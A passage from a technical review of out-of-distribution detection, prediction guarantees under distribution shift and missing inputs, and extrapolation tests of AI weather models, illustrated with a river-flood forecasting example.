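| Mahalanobis, residual network | 0.969 | 0.997 | 0.740 | 0.554 |
| MSP, feedforward network | 0.512 | 0.134 | 0.660 | 0.524 |
| Energy, feedforward network | 0.514 | 0.144 | 0.659 | 0.523 |
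| MSP, attention-based network | 0.743 | 0.661 | 0.776 | 0.534 |

Several detectors scored almost perfectly on the far test. The feedforward network's AUROC of 0.134 means that it usually assigned lower uncertainty to patients from the other database than to patients from its own. An attention-based network avoided this reversal, but it was still overconfident in some directions in a simple two-dimensional example.

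The near results partly reflect a real overlap between groups, since a patient of 69 may have the same readings as one of 71. Overlap is a weaker explanation in another test, where the researchers multiplied one input by 10. The best AUROCs in that test were 0.844 on eICU and 0.784 on MIMIC-IV. Some of the shortfall from a perfect score of 1 may also be unavoidable, because an input of zero stays zero when multiplied.

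These studies provide little evidence about detection with missing inputs. Ulmer and colleagues filled gaps with means, and Azizmalayeri and colleagues removed patients with missing values in the inputs they used. Both groups also gave the detectors the number of measurements for each variable. Hospitals differ in how often they measure patients, so the detectors may have succeeded on far cases partly by recognising those differences rather than unfamiliar illnesses. A builder can check this by removing the counts and repeating the test. Zadorozhny, Thoral and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Medical Applications*, recommend testing detectors on the particular dataset before choosing one.

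### Tests on time series

Gungor, Rios and colleagues (*TS-OOD*, 2025) tested detectors on 13 datasets with several variables per series, including hand movements and sensor readings from sports. For each dataset, they trained a classifier on half the classes and treated the other half as unfamiliar. Familiar and unfamiliar series therefore came from the same source, which makes them harder to tell apart than, for example, brain recordings and factory data.

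Most of the detectors, including MSP, were unreliable on these data. *Deep feature modelling* performed best. It compresses a classifier's features separately for each class and scores how badly the compressed version reconstructs them. Across datasets, its detection performance correlated more strongly with classifier accuracy (0.885) than MSP's did (0.491). Some of the poor results may come from weak classifiers, because ten of the 13 datasets have fewer than 300 training series and the classifiers used only half the classes.

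Lunardi and colleagues argue that splitting one dataset by class leaves out changes in sensors and recording conditions. They trained a classifier on each of 158 datasets and used the others as unfamiliar data. The choice of score made a large difference, even when the unfamiliar datasets were of the same general type, such as other motion recordings. With the same classifiers and one variable per series, the average AUROC was 0.545 for MSP and 0.919 for the Mahalanobis distance. With several variables, the figures were 0.552 and 0.876. Their own training method, HyperTF, raised them to 0.939 and 0.978.

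In both studies, features were more useful than class probabilities, but the studies apply to different risks. Separate datasets can differ in equipment and preparation, and those differences may be easier to detect than a new kind of event. The results of Lunardi and colleagues are the better guide when the risk is that someone will connect a different sensor. *TS-OOD* is more relevant to a new kind of flood recorded by the same sensors, and its results are less encouraging.

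### The case against detectors based on classifiers

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that the main problem with these detectors is that they measure the wrong quantity, which better scores cannot fix. Feature-based detectors measure whether an input's features are far from those seen in training, and logit-based detectors measure whether the network is uncertain about the label, but neither measures the probability that the input came from a different distribution.

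In their simplest example, the researchers trained a network to recognise airplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy, then showed it dogs. Using the Mahalanobis distance between features to detect the dogs gave an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. Training had favoured only features that separate the three classes. Cats and dogs share most of the features that distinguish a cat from a vehicle, so the dogs' features were close to the cats'.

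The river example has the same problem. A network that has learned the rule needs only one feature, X1 + 2·X2, which has a variance of 7.4. For a rainfall of 2 and a gauge reading of −2, this feature is −2 and its squared distance is 4/7.4 = 0.54. The input had a squared distance of 20, but the network has discarded the information that made the input unusual.

Scores based on label uncertainty can rank the same inputs backwards. Suppose a classifier predicts whether the level will be above average. When both readings are 0, the input is as ordinary as possible, but the correct probability of an above-average level is 50%. At the strange input, that probability is only 2.3%, so a classifier that follows the rule is 97.7% certain of its prediction. MSP would therefore flag the ordinary input first. Li and colleagues found both kinds of error in real images. For example, MSP and similar scores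 had AUROCs of only about 0.6 when the familiar images contained several objects and so had more than one reasonable label.

The researchers also examined the usual remedies:

- **Ensembles.** As training data increase, the networks agree more, even about unfamiliar inputs. With unlimited data, every linear river forecaster learns X1 + 2·X2 and gives the same forecast for the strange hour.
- **An extra class for unfamiliar inputs.** A network learned keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other". It then detected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but missed hamsters and mice.
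- **Training on outliers.** Teaching a network to be uncertain about a set of outliers improved detection on most tests with new classes. But it reduced accuracy by over 10% on images whose appearance had changed but whose correct label had not.
- **Larger models.** Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier to separate the features of familiar and unfamiliar images, using examples of both. Even for a very large pre-trained model, its AUROC on a difficult dataset was more than 0.05 below perfect. They call this error irreducible, although a nonlinear classifier might do better.

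Density models avoid the classifier, but they estimate only p(x | familiar), and the probability that an input is unfamiliar depends on the ratio p(x | unfamiliar)/p(x | familiar). Li and colleagues give an example in which familiar values have mean 0, unfamiliar values have mean 2, and both have variance 1. A perfect model of the familiar data assigns −2 and 2 the same density, and its AUROC is 0.86. Ranking higher values as more unfamiliar gives 0.92, but the builder would have to know whether unfamiliar values tend to be higher or lower.

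### When detection can still work

The best reply to this critique is that users often want to know whether a prediction is likely to be wrong, not where the input came from. *Limitations of Out-of-Distribution Detection in 3D Medical Image Segmentation* notes that a model trained to outline diseased tissue often correctly marks nothing in scans of healthy people, even when researchers label those scans as OOD. *General OOD detection via model-aware and subspace-aware variable priority* takes a related approach for tables, and bases its score on which variables the fitted model has learned are important for the prediction.

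By this standard, MSP ranks the two river inputs correctly. If the rule still holds, the classifier will misclassify about half of the ordinary hours with both readings at 0, but only about 2.3% of hours like the strange one. Confirming that the rule holds for inputs unlike the training data requires outcomes from such cases. The reply also fails for the dogs, because the classifier mislabels every one. MSP is therefore useful for finding likely errors among familiar inputs, but a high value is weak evidence that an unfamiliar input is safe to classify.

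In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) use learning theory to study when a program can learn to detect unfamiliar inputs from familiar examples alone. The *support* of a distribution is, roughly, the set of inputs it can produce. If the supports of the familiar and unfamiliar distributions overlap, perfect detection is impossible in general. They proved that perfect detection can be impossible to learn even when the supports do not overlap, because any finite set of examples leaves gaps between them that could belong to either distribution.

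Detection can be learned if the supports are more than a known distance τ apart. The program accepts an input if it lies within τ of a training case and raises an alarm otherwise. It never misses an unfamiliar input, because none can lie that close to a familiar one. False alarms become rarer as the training cases fill in the familiar region. If that region also has a known maximum size, the builder can calculate in advance how many cases are enough to make false alarms rare. Garov and Chaudhuri also show that detection can be learned when the supports may touch, under other assumptions, such as a limit on how abruptly the density can change.

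For example, suppose familiar values are spread evenly between 0 and 10, τ is 1, and the range is divided into ten cells of length 1. A new familiar value can raise a false alarm only if its cell contains no training case. With 50 training cases, the probability of this is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. With five such inputs, the cells must be small enough that any two points in a cell are within 1 of each other, and covering the region takes about 6.4 million cells.

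These theorems apply to the alarm, not to the accuracy of the forecast, which requires separate assumptions. They support far detection only when the distributions are actually separate. The river's normal distributions overlap everywhere, so even a squared distance of 20 is rare but possible.

Missing inputs can remove the separation. Two groups of hours may be far apart when both rainfall and the gauge reading are recorded, yet cover the same range of rainfall. If the gauge fails, their supports coincide, and more training data cannot separate them. The distance τ must therefore hold for the inputs that remain under each mask. A builder with some examples of unfamiliar hours can test this by hiding their gauge readings and recalculating the AUROC.

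## What can be guaranteed outside the training distribution

A detector's alarm indicates that an input is unfamiliar, but it does not measure how wrong the forecast might be. Any limit on the error depends on an assumption about what stays the same outside the training distribution.

### Why nothing follows without an assumption

Suppose the upstream gauge never read above 3 in the training period. Three rules for the level at the town all give X1 + 2·X2 up to that reading. Above it, the first rule continues unchanged. Under the second, the river spills onto a flood plain, and each further unit on the gauge adds only 0.5 to the level. Under the third, the river enters a narrow gorge, and each further unit adds 5. With rainfall at 2 and the gauge at 5, the levels are 12, 9 and 18.

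All three rules fit every past case equally well, so a forecaster gets the same training, validation and test scores whichever is true. For any forecast it makes at a reading of 5, some rule that fits the data puts the true level arbitrarily far from that forecast. Limiting the possible error requires an assumption, because more data from below 3 would not help. For example, if each further unit on the gauge adds between 0 and 4 to the level, the level in this hour must lie between 8 and 16. The builder has to get the limits of 0 and 4 from knowledge of the valley.

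Lee, Dobriban and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2024), in *Simultaneous Conformal Prediction of Missing Outcomes with Propensity Score ε-Discretization*, prove a related result about prediction intervals for missing outcomes. They assume that whether an outcome is missing depends only on the inputs. If the inputs are continuous, a method that assumes nothing else cannot guarantee average coverage for the missing outcomes while keeping the average interval length bounded, because two cases almost never have exactly the same inputs and similar inputs need not have similar outcomes.

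### A bound on the error in a new setting

Ben-David and colleagues published the best-known bound for a model that moves to a new setting in *A theory of learning from different domains* (2010). It applies to a classifier h that chooses between two labels and comes from a fixed class of classifiers:

new error of h ≤ old error of h + D + λ.

D measures how much the inputs differ between the two settings. It is the largest change, from one setting to the other, in how often any two classifiers in the class disagree. The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of old and new error that any single classifier in the class can reach. If λ is large, no classifier in the class works well in both settings.

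A builder can estimate the old error from labelled training cases and D from unlabelled inputs, but estimating λ requires labels from the new setting.

In the dam example from the previous section, the classifier used while the gauge is down predicts an above-average level at the town whenever rainfall is above average. The class contains all classifiers that apply one threshold to rainfall.

| | If the dam had not been built | After the dam |
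|---|---|---|
| Old error | 22.6% | 22.6% |
| D | 0 | 0 |
| λ | 45.1% | 75.9% |
| Bound on the new error | 67.7% | 98.5% |
| Actual new error | 22.6% | 53.4% |

The dam leaves the distribution of rainfall unchanged, so D is 0 in both columns and the unlabelled data look the same. The bound is also loose. It is mainly useful for showing that a model builder who claims a model will work elsewhere has to assume that λ is small.

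The survey *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Time Series* (Wu, Teng and colleagues, 2025) defines concept shift as a change in the relationship between inputs and outcomes. It also describes error bounds for time series. These bounds hold only if the dependence between readings fades as the time between them grows, and they include a term for the difference between the training distribution and the future one. That term would include the effect of a new dam, but nobody can calculate it before the dam exists.

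### Three guarantees for prediction intervals

Split conformal prediction guarantees coverage only if new cases are exchangeable with the calibration cases. Three extensions replace this condition with a different one. The table assumes a coverage target of 90%.

| Method | What the builder needs | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted conformal prediction | The exact change in the input distribution, and no change in the outcome for given inputs | At least 90% on average over new cases |
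| Bounds for non-exchangeable data | A limit on the size of the shift | At least 90% minus a charge for the shift |
| Adaptive conformal inference | Outcomes that keep arriving | Close to 90% on average over a long period |

*Weighted conformal prediction* is for covariate shift, where only the inputs change. It gives each calibration case the weight

w(x) = density of x among new cases / density of x among calibration cases,

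and takes a weighted quantile of the scores. The new case also counts, with its own weight attached to an infinite score. As Lee and colleagues note, the guarantee holds for any sample size when this ratio is known.

In the earlier example, the gauge was out in 20% of hours, and a half-width of 1.96 covered 95% of the hours with a reading and 70% of those without. If outages rise to 60%, overall coverage falls to 0.4 × 95% + 0.6 × 70% = 80%. Because the mask is one of the inputs, the builder can correct for the change by weighting outage hours by 0.6/0.2 = 3 and the others by 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. The half-width then grows to about 2.65, and overall coverage returns to 90%.

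That average combines 99% coverage with the gauge and 84% without it. Calibrating separately for each mask would have been better here. The resulting half-widths of 1.64 and 3.10 keep 90% coverage in both groups at any outage rate, as long as the cause of the outages stays the same, and the builder doesn't need to know the new rate. Weighting is more useful when a continuous input changes, such as at a site with heavier rain, because there are then no groups to calibrate separately.

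Weighting has three weaknesses:

- A wrong ratio gives the wrong coverage. If the builder expects outages in 40% of hours and they occur in 60%, the half-width is 2.32 and coverage is 86%.
- The calibration data must contain every kind of case that will occur. The builder who deleted all the outage hours has nothing to reweight. Where such cases are merely rare, the interval is infinite whenever the new case carries more than 10% of the total weight.
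- The outcome must depend on the inputs as before. After the dam, all the weights still equal 1 when the gauge is out, and the interval 2.2·X1 ± 3.10 covers only 69% of the levels.

For unrecorded outcomes, Lee and colleagues avoid their own impossibility result by also assuming that the builder knows each case's probability of having a recorded outcome. They group cases by this probability, for example all patients with a 30% to 35% chance of being tested. Within a narrow group, testing is almost independent of the outcome, so the builder can use tested patients to calibrate the intervals for untested ones. The guarantee of 90% coverage applies on average over all the missing outcomes, not within each group, and it weakens if the builder has to estimate the probabilities.

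The *bounds for non-exchangeable data* limit how much coverage a shift can remove, but don't correct for the shift. If the calibration cases come from one distribution and the new case from another, coverage can fall by at most the total variation distance between the two. When outages rise from 20% to 60%, this distance is 0.4, so coverage is at least 50%. The builder can get a tighter bound by comparing only the score distributions. Large and small errors occur under both masks, so these distributions are only 0.12 apart, which guarantees 78% coverage, close to the actual 80%.

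*Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2023) extends this idea to gradual change. When cases are independent, the loss of coverage is at most twice the weighted average distance between the distribution of each calibration case and that of the new one. Suppose the river drifts so that the distribution t days ago is at most 0.001·t from today's. With one case a day, calibrating on the last 200 days guarantees 70% coverage, and using only the last 50 days guarantees 85%. These guarantees again depend on an assumption, here the daily limit of 0.001. Using fewer cases also makes the interval width less stable, and the builder has to fix the weights before seeing the data.

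*Adaptive conformal inference*, which Gibbs and Candès proposed in 2021, changes the target as outcomes arrive. After each outcome, the program updates the allowed miss rate α_t:

α_(t+1) = α_t + γ × (0.1 − miss_t),

where miss_t is 1 if the last interval missed the outcome and 0 if it didn't. With γ = 0.01, a miss lowers α_t by 0.009 and so widens the next interval, and a hit raises it by 0.001.

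The guarantee needs no assumption about the data. If α_t falls below 0, the interval becomes infinite, so it can't miss and α_t rises again. If α_t exceeds 1, the interval is empty, so it must miss and α_t falls. As a result, α_t stays between −0.01 and 1.01. This limits the sum of all the updates, so after T outcomes the average miss rate is within 0.91/(0.01·T) of 10%. For a year of hourly outcomes, that is about one percentage point.

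When outages rise from 20% to 60%, α_t has to fall from 0.10 to about 0.04. On average, it makes most of that drop in a week. But the method can't react while nobody is reading the level at the town, and it doesn't guarantee coverage at any particular hour. If floods occupy 2% of the year, intervals that miss every flood can still reach 90% coverage. Running a separate α_t for outage hours extends the guarantee to those hours, but the guarantee then takes longer to become precise.

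### Predictions that no missing value could change

For some incomplete cases, the prediction is *certain*, meaning that the model gives the same answer for every admissible value of the missing inputs. Certainty applies to a single case and requires no probabilities, only a range that contains the missing value.

Suppose a classifier closes the riverside road if X1 + 2·X2 is above 4, where X1 is rainfall and X2 is the gauge reading. The gauge is down, and the builder considers any reading from −3 to 3 admissible. If rainfall is 1, the sum could be anywhere from −5 to 7, so the decision is uncertain. If rainfall is −2.5, the sum is at most 3.5, so the road certainly stays open. In practice, the decision is certain only in hours when rainfall is below −2, which make up 2.3% of outages.

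A recent reading narrows the range of values a missing one could have. If the gauge worked an hour ago and its reading can change by at most 1 per hour, the prediction is certain in 78% of outages. If the gauge last worked three hours ago, the reading could have changed by up to 3, and the share falls to 23%. The hourly limit isn't strict, because in this example the reading changes by more than 1 about once every 640 hours.

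In the Slovenian survey analysed by Molenberghs and colleagues, the classifier is a simple rule rather than a network, and it counts a no to either of two questions as a no. About 69% of people were certain to count as a yes and 10% as a no, whatever their missing answers were. The classification of the remaining 21% depended on the missing answers. The 79% whose classification was certain includes everyone who answered both questions, so the share was lower among people with missing answers.

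Checking the ends of the range is enough for a linear classifier but not for a network. Suppose a small network computes 2 − ReLU(x2) − ReLU(−x2) and raises an alarm if the result is positive. The result is −1 at both ends of the range, −3 and 3, but 2 at 0. A safe method is to pass the whole range through the layers. Each ReLU term lies between 0 and 3, so the result lies between −4 and 2, and the program correctly does not classify the prediction as certain. The true range is −1 to 2. Because the method can overestimate the range, it can also reject predictions that are certain.

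A certain prediction can still be false, because the certificate shows only that repairing the gauge would not have changed the prediction. If the gauge would have made the sum 3.5, the classifier leaves the road open, but noise raises the level above 4 in 31% of such hours. A classifier that always leaves the road open is certain in every case, including those where it is wrong.

### How networks extrapolate

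A trained network still produces an output for inputs far from its training data, and the type of unit it uses determines how that output behaves. Each ReLU unit is either off or linear, so a finite ReLU network divides the input space into finitely many regions and computes a linear function in each. An input that keeps moving in one direction eventually enters a region it never leaves, and from there the output changes linearly with distance.

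Suppose the true relationship is y = x², with training data between 0 and 3. The network

ReLU(x) + 2·ReLU(x − 1) + 2·ReLU(x − 2)

is exact at 0, 1, 2 and 3 and never more than 0.25 off between them. Beyond 3 it continues with a slope of 5. At x = 10 it gives 44, and the true value is 100. A test set drawn from the same range as the training data would not reveal this. Had the true relationship become a straight line with a slope of 5 at x = 3, the same network would have been right.

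Sigmoid units level off instead. The network with one hidden unit from the first section had v = 2.1 and c = 0.2 after its first training step. Its hidden unit never exceeds 1, so the network with these values cannot forecast a level above 2.1 + 0.2 = 2.3, however large the flood.

This linear growth causes the false confidence in classifiers described earlier. Hein and colleagues proved in 2019 that, under a mild condition on the final region, a ReLU classifier's highest class probability approaches 1 as the input moves outward in almost any direction. Dividing all the logits by a constant, a common correction for overconfidence, only makes this happen farther out. In the earlier example with logits of 2x and 0, halving them still gives a probability of 0.99995 at x = 10.

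### Weather models and storms withheld from training

Weather forecasting offers some of the best tests of extrapolation in large networks, because researchers have decades of global data and can choose which events to withhold from training. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, did this with FourCastNet, a network that predicts the atmosphere six hours ahead and then continues from its own output. They trained 25 networks on data for 1979 to 2015 from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather from observations and a physical model, with five networks for each of five versions of the data. They then tested the networks on 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023. The central pressure of these storms, a measure of their strength, fell below 970 hPa.

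| Training data | Forecasts of Category 5 cyclones |
|---|---|
| Everything | Fairly good, though somewhat too weak |
| A random quarter removed, but all strong cyclones kept | Similar |
| All samples with tropical pressures below 988 hPa removed | Pressure barely fell below 980 hPa |
| Such samples removed in one ocean basin only | In that basin, many storms fell well below 970 hPa |

The second row shows that having less data was not the problem. When the researchers started the networks in the third row from a storm already stronger than any in their training data, the networks forecast that it would weaken. These networks forecast ordinary global weather as accurately as the other networks did, so an average score would have hidden the failure.

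The training data in the third row still included storms outside the tropics with equally low pressures, but these didn't help, probably because they get their energy from a different process. Strong cyclones in another ocean did help. An input is therefore familiar only if the training data included the same process at that strength, so checking the range of each variable can miss unfamiliar inputs. The researchers also tested whether the forecasts obeyed a known balance between wind and pressure. Networks trained with and without strong cyclones violated it about equally, so enforcing the balance might not fix the failure.

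*Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025), from the same research group, examines three AI models' forecasts of Dubai's unprecedented rainfall in 2024. One of the models, GraphCast, predicted the rainfall well, plausibly because it had learned from similar storms in other regions.

### Weather models and broken records

In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) compared three trained AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, with HRES, the European weather centre's high-resolution physical model. They collected every case in 2020 in which a place broke its own record for that calendar month, counting from 1979, including 162,751 heat records. The AI models were mostly more accurate across all weather, but HRES had smaller errors on heat,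 cold and wind records at almost all forecast lengths. The AI models forecast temperatures that were too low during record heat, and the error grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the record was broken.

Zhang and colleagues take this as strong evidence of an extrapolation problem, but a perfect forecaster can produce the same pattern when the tester selects cases by their outcome. Without the gauge, the best river forecast is 2.2·X1. When the level reaches 6, these forecasts average 3.5, and when it reaches 9, they average 5.2. The shortfall grows from 2.5 to 3.8 because the highest levels are partly caused by events that cannot be detected from rainfall alone. Selecting cases by outcome also favors models that forecast extremes too often, a problem known as the forecaster's dilemma. Zhang and colleagues knew of this problem, and they reached the same conclusion when they selected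 cases in which the forecast, rather than the observation, broke the record.

In *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026) scored all cases instead, whether or not an extreme occurred. They first converted each model's single forecasts into probabilities with the same statistical procedure. GraphCast and FuXi were then more informative than HRES in most settings, including at record-breaking thresholds. This shows that the AI forecasts contained useful information about extremes. It does not show that a user could have extracted that information in time, because the procedure was fitted to the same year of outcomes on which the models were scored, including the records.

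Newer AI models produce an *ensemble*, a set of possible forecasts, so probabilities can be compared directly. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compared two such models with the European centre's physical ensemble on land temperatures in 2022. The table covers heat records, and its first row is for forecasts three days ahead.

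| | Physical ensemble | Same, statistically corrected | WeatherGen (AI) | WeatherNext 2 (AI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reduction in Brier score | Baseline | 14% | 21% | 24% |
| Records hotter than every forecast in the ensemble | 39–45% | 9–16% | 11–21% | 9–17% |

Wessel and colleagues argue that the earlier comparison was unfair because a network trained on squared error forecasts the average of the possible outcomes, while HRES produces one physically possible outcome. This explains why the older AI models forecast too few records, but it is a weaker explanation for their larger errors on the records that occurred. In the river example, adding random noise to the best forecast would make it vary as much as real levels do, but the noise would be unrelated to the actual level, so the average shortfall at high levels would remain. HRES's errors on those records may also have been smaller because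 it had better information about the events or because it ran too warm.

The ranking also depends on which data the forecasts are checked against. Wessel and colleagues used the centre's own operational analysis for the main results. When they used ERA5 instead, the physical ensemble had the better Brier score for records three days ahead. The AI models did better again when checked against measurements from 5,778 weather stations, but half of the station records were still hotter than every AI forecast, while 62% to 63% were hotter than every forecast in the physical ensemble.

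These results are compatible with the failure on withheld cyclones. A temperature that breaks the record in London may be ordinary in Madrid, so a network can forecast it by applying what it learned from other places. The withheld cyclones had no counterpart anywhere in the training data. Wessel and colleagues say their results, which cover one variable in one year, don't rule out limits to extrapolation.

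AI weather models are still weak at forecasting cyclone intensity. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, found that FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, gave better probabilities for a storm's position than the physical ensemble for about 90% of 41 cyclones in 2025. But FGN and another AI model, GenCast, tended to underestimate peak winds, while the physical ensemble's average error stayed below 10%. Most of these cyclones were probably no stronger than those in the training data, so these results are evidence about rare events more than unseen ones.

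The size of the error also varies between models. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) examined four extreme events and found that AIFS, the European centre's own AI model, barely damped the June 2021 heatwave in the Pacific Northwest. Damping was stronger in cold extremes. Differences between models were more closely related to their training than to the type of network, although four events can't establish a general rule.

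*Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (Tsao, Chaney and colleagues, October 2026) describes a model, StormGen, that generated storms beyond its training range. The researchers withheld the 96 most extreme storm windows in southeast Texas, including Hurricane Harvey, from training. Given the first hours of a withheld storm, StormGen generated 32 possible continuations. For a typical storm, 34% of them came within a factor of 1.25 of both its actual duration and its peak rainfall. The result supports using StormGen to create scenarios for testing flood defences. It doesn't show that the model could have predicted that a particular storm would become extreme, because the researchers had instructed it to produce an extreme storm.

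The river builder can easily repeat the withholding experiment by removing every flood above a chosen level from the training data, retraining the network, and testing it on those floods. A second network, trained after removing the same number of ordinary hours, shows how much of any drop in accuracy comes from having less data. If the first network's forecasts level off near the highest flood in its training data, the final network will probably do the same in a flood larger than any on record. If they don't, the builder has some evidence that the final network can extrapolate that far beyond its own training data, but only for floods with the same causes.

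## Deciding whether the evidence is enough, and what to do when it is not

A network that makes no errors in its test may still fail in use. How high its failure rate could still be depends on how many test cases there were and how closely they were related.

### How much a test can show

If a model fails with probability p in each of n independent cases, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n, the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%. So after 300 cases without a failure, the true rate could still be about 1%.

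When a mask is rare, a test set may contain too few cases of it to estimate the model's accuracy precisely. A mask that occurs in 0.5% of cases appears in about 50 of 10,000 test cases. If the model is correct in 45 of them, its estimated accuracy is 90%, but the exact 95% interval runs from about 78% to 97%. If the model were correct in 9,000 of all 10,000 cases, the interval would run from 89.4% to 90.6%. To show that the failure rate for the rare mask is below 1%, the builder needs about 300 cases with that mask and no failures, which requires about 60,000 test cases in total.

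Correlated cases count for less because they tend to succeed or fail together. If each outage supplies m hours, and the results of two hours in the same outage have correlation r, then n hours are worth about

n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

independent ones. With five outages of ten hours and r = 0.5, the 50 hours are worth about nine. If the model never fails in them, the upper limit on its failure rate is about 28%, compared with 5.8% for 50 independent hours. The same reasoning applies to sites. If a model works at ten randomly chosen hospitals, it could still fail at up to 26% of hospitals, however many patients each of the ten supplied.

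If a mask, site or period is absent from the test set, the test results are consistent with any failure rate there, from 0% to 100%. A mask that occurs once in 10,000 cases has a 37% chance of being absent from a test set of 10,000. Claims about how the network performs on an absent mask must rest on assumptions, for example that values are missing completely at random (MCAR).

### Sample size when the training data have gaps

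Missing data also raise the number of cases needed to build a model. *Incorporating Missing Data Considerations into Sample Size Calculations* (Martin, Bladon and colleagues, 2026) simulated clinical models with ten inputs and an outcome that affects 20% of patients. A standard formula, which assumes complete data, gave a minimum of 897 patients. The study measured overfitting by the *calibration slope*, which is 1 when the predicted risks are spread correctly and below 1 when they are too extreme.

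With complete data, a model trained on 897 patients had a 53% chance of a calibration slope between 0.9 and 1.1. When 40% to 60% of patients lacked at least one input, the chance fell below 40%. When 60% of patients lacked an input, models built with multiple imputation needed twice as many patients to do about as well as models trained on complete data. Penalising large weights corrected the average slope, but the slope from any single training set was still almost as uncertain.

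As a rough adjustment, Martin and colleagues suggest dividing the standard minimum by the share of data that is not missing. With 40% missing, 897 becomes 897/0.6 = 1,495. They prefer a simulation for the planned model:

1. Generate a large artificial population with realistic inputs, outcomes and masks.
2. Draw a training set of the planned size, handle its gaps as planned, and train the model.
3. Score the model on the population. Include gaps there only if the model will meet them in use.
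4. Repeat many times, and increase the size until enough of the models meet the target.

They tried this for a model of deaths in intensive care, using records with 22% of the data missing. The formula gave a sample size of 2,836 patients, but fewer than 45% of the models trained on that many had a slope in the target range. With 4,254 patients, 56% to 73% did, depending on how the builder handled the missing data.

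These studies used logistic regression, so their figures are not a guide to neural networks, which usually have far more weights. The simulation works for any model, but it determines only the size of the training set. The size of the test set depends on the number of cases needed for each mask.

### Narrowing the permitted use

When the evidence is limited, the builder can restrict the model to the conditions the test covered. The river forecaster might be approved for one river, and only while the gauge is working or has been out for no more than three days. The program should enforce these limits by checking the site, the mask and the length of the gap, because users may forget a restriction that appears only in a manual.

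### Answering only some cases

*Selective prediction* lets a model refuse the cases it is most likely to get wrong. Researchers plot the error against the share of cases answered, which they call coverage. This is unrelated to the coverage of prediction intervals.

Suppose the gauge fails at random, and the road floods when the level at the town passes 4. The program uses rainfall to calculate the probability of a flood. It predicts the more likely outcome, but only when the chance of error is below a chosen limit.

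| Limit on the chance of error | Outage hours answered | Error among answered hours | Share of floods in refused hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 7.3% | 0% |
| 20% | 87% | 3.4% | 60% |
| 10% | 77% | 1.9% | 81% |
| 5% | 66% | 1.0% | 91% |

With a limit of 10%, the program withholds its predictions for less than a quarter of the hours, and its error falls from 7.3% to 1.9%. But the hours without predictions contain 81% of the floods, because the uncertain hours are mostly hours of heavy rain. The error alone is therefore a misleading measure of how useful the program is.

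The road floods in 29% of the refused hours, compared with 8% of all outage hours, so a refusal is itself a warning. The operator should decide in advance how to respond to a refusal, such as by closing the road or sending an observer.

The builder should set the limit on validation data, then measure the error and the share of inputs answered on test data, separately for each mask. The method relies on the model's probabilities, so it needs a separate alarm for inputs far from the training data.

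### Falling back on a simpler model

For refused cases, the program can switch to a *fallback model* that uses only inputs that are almost always recorded. Such a model has fewer weights to learn and can be tested on more cases. If 20 rare masks have 50 test cases each, testing them separately gives 20 imprecise estimates, but a fallback shared by all of them can be tested on 1,000 cases. The result is an average over the masks, so the fallback may still do badly for a mask with an unusual cause.

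The fallback model should be trained on cases like those it will be used for. *Non-Invariance in Nested Prediction Models under Selective Predictor Availability* (2026) examines a full model and a simpler one that lacks an input doctors measure in only some patients. Selective measurement matters when the input adds information about the outcome and tends to differ between measured and unmeasured patients who are otherwise alike.

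In the earlier lactate example, a fallback model trained only on the 300 tested patients would predict 140 deaths among the 700 untested patients, of whom 14 died.

### Whether the missing value could change the decision

Sometimes the missing value can still be obtained. A nurse can take a blood sample, or someone can drive out to read the gauge. Jin, Mazhude and colleagues (2026), in *A Personalized Computational Framework for Assessing the Sufficiency of Partially Observed Data*, check for each patient whether this is necessary:

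1. Draw 100 plausible sets of values for the missing inputs, using chained equations.
2. Run the model on each set to get 100 risk scores.
3. If all 100 scores lie on the same side of the decision threshold, use the prediction. Otherwise, obtain more inputs.

This check covers only plausible values, whereas the certain predictions described earlier had to hold for every admissible value. More cases therefore pass, but the result depends on the imputer. By the 3/n rule, even if all 100 scores fall on the same side of the decision threshold, there is still up to a 3% chance that the real value would change the decision.

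The verdict can also depend on which random draws are sampled. When the gauge is down and rainfall is average, the sum X1 + 2·X2 has a 0.6% chance of exceeding the threshold of 4. All 100 draws fall below the threshold 54% of the time, so the same hour could easily pass or fail. With 1,000 draws, it would almost always fail. A more stable rule would allow up to a fixed share of draws, such as 1%, to fall on the other side of the threshold.

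Jin and colleagues tested the method on two random forests. One used 12 inputs to predict which heart-surgery patients would need a ventilator for more than a day, and the other used 35 inputs to predict death within ten years among outpatients. Half the inputs or fewer were enough for 86% of the surgery patients and 91% of the outpatients. About 75% of the surgery patients did not need the heart ultrasound, which is relatively slow and costly.

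Jin and colleagues call the 86% and 91% figures idealised because they supplied the most informative inputs first, and gaps in real data don't follow that order. A prediction can be certain or pass the check and still be wrong. The researchers also tested the imputer only on recorded values they had hidden, not on values doctors had chosen not to measure.

Patients who needed more than half the inputs were harder to predict even when every input was available. The outpatient model had an AUC of 0.46 in this group and 0.87 in the rest. Part of the difference comes from how the group was selected, since these patients mostly had scores close to the threshold, which made them hard to rank. Still, collecting every input may not produce a reliable prediction for some patients.

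### What a missing value is worth

Zhang, Ma and Zhu (2026), in *Is It Worth Collecting Additional Covariates?*, measure the value of an input by how much it narrows the prediction interval:

gain = half-width without the input − half-width with it.

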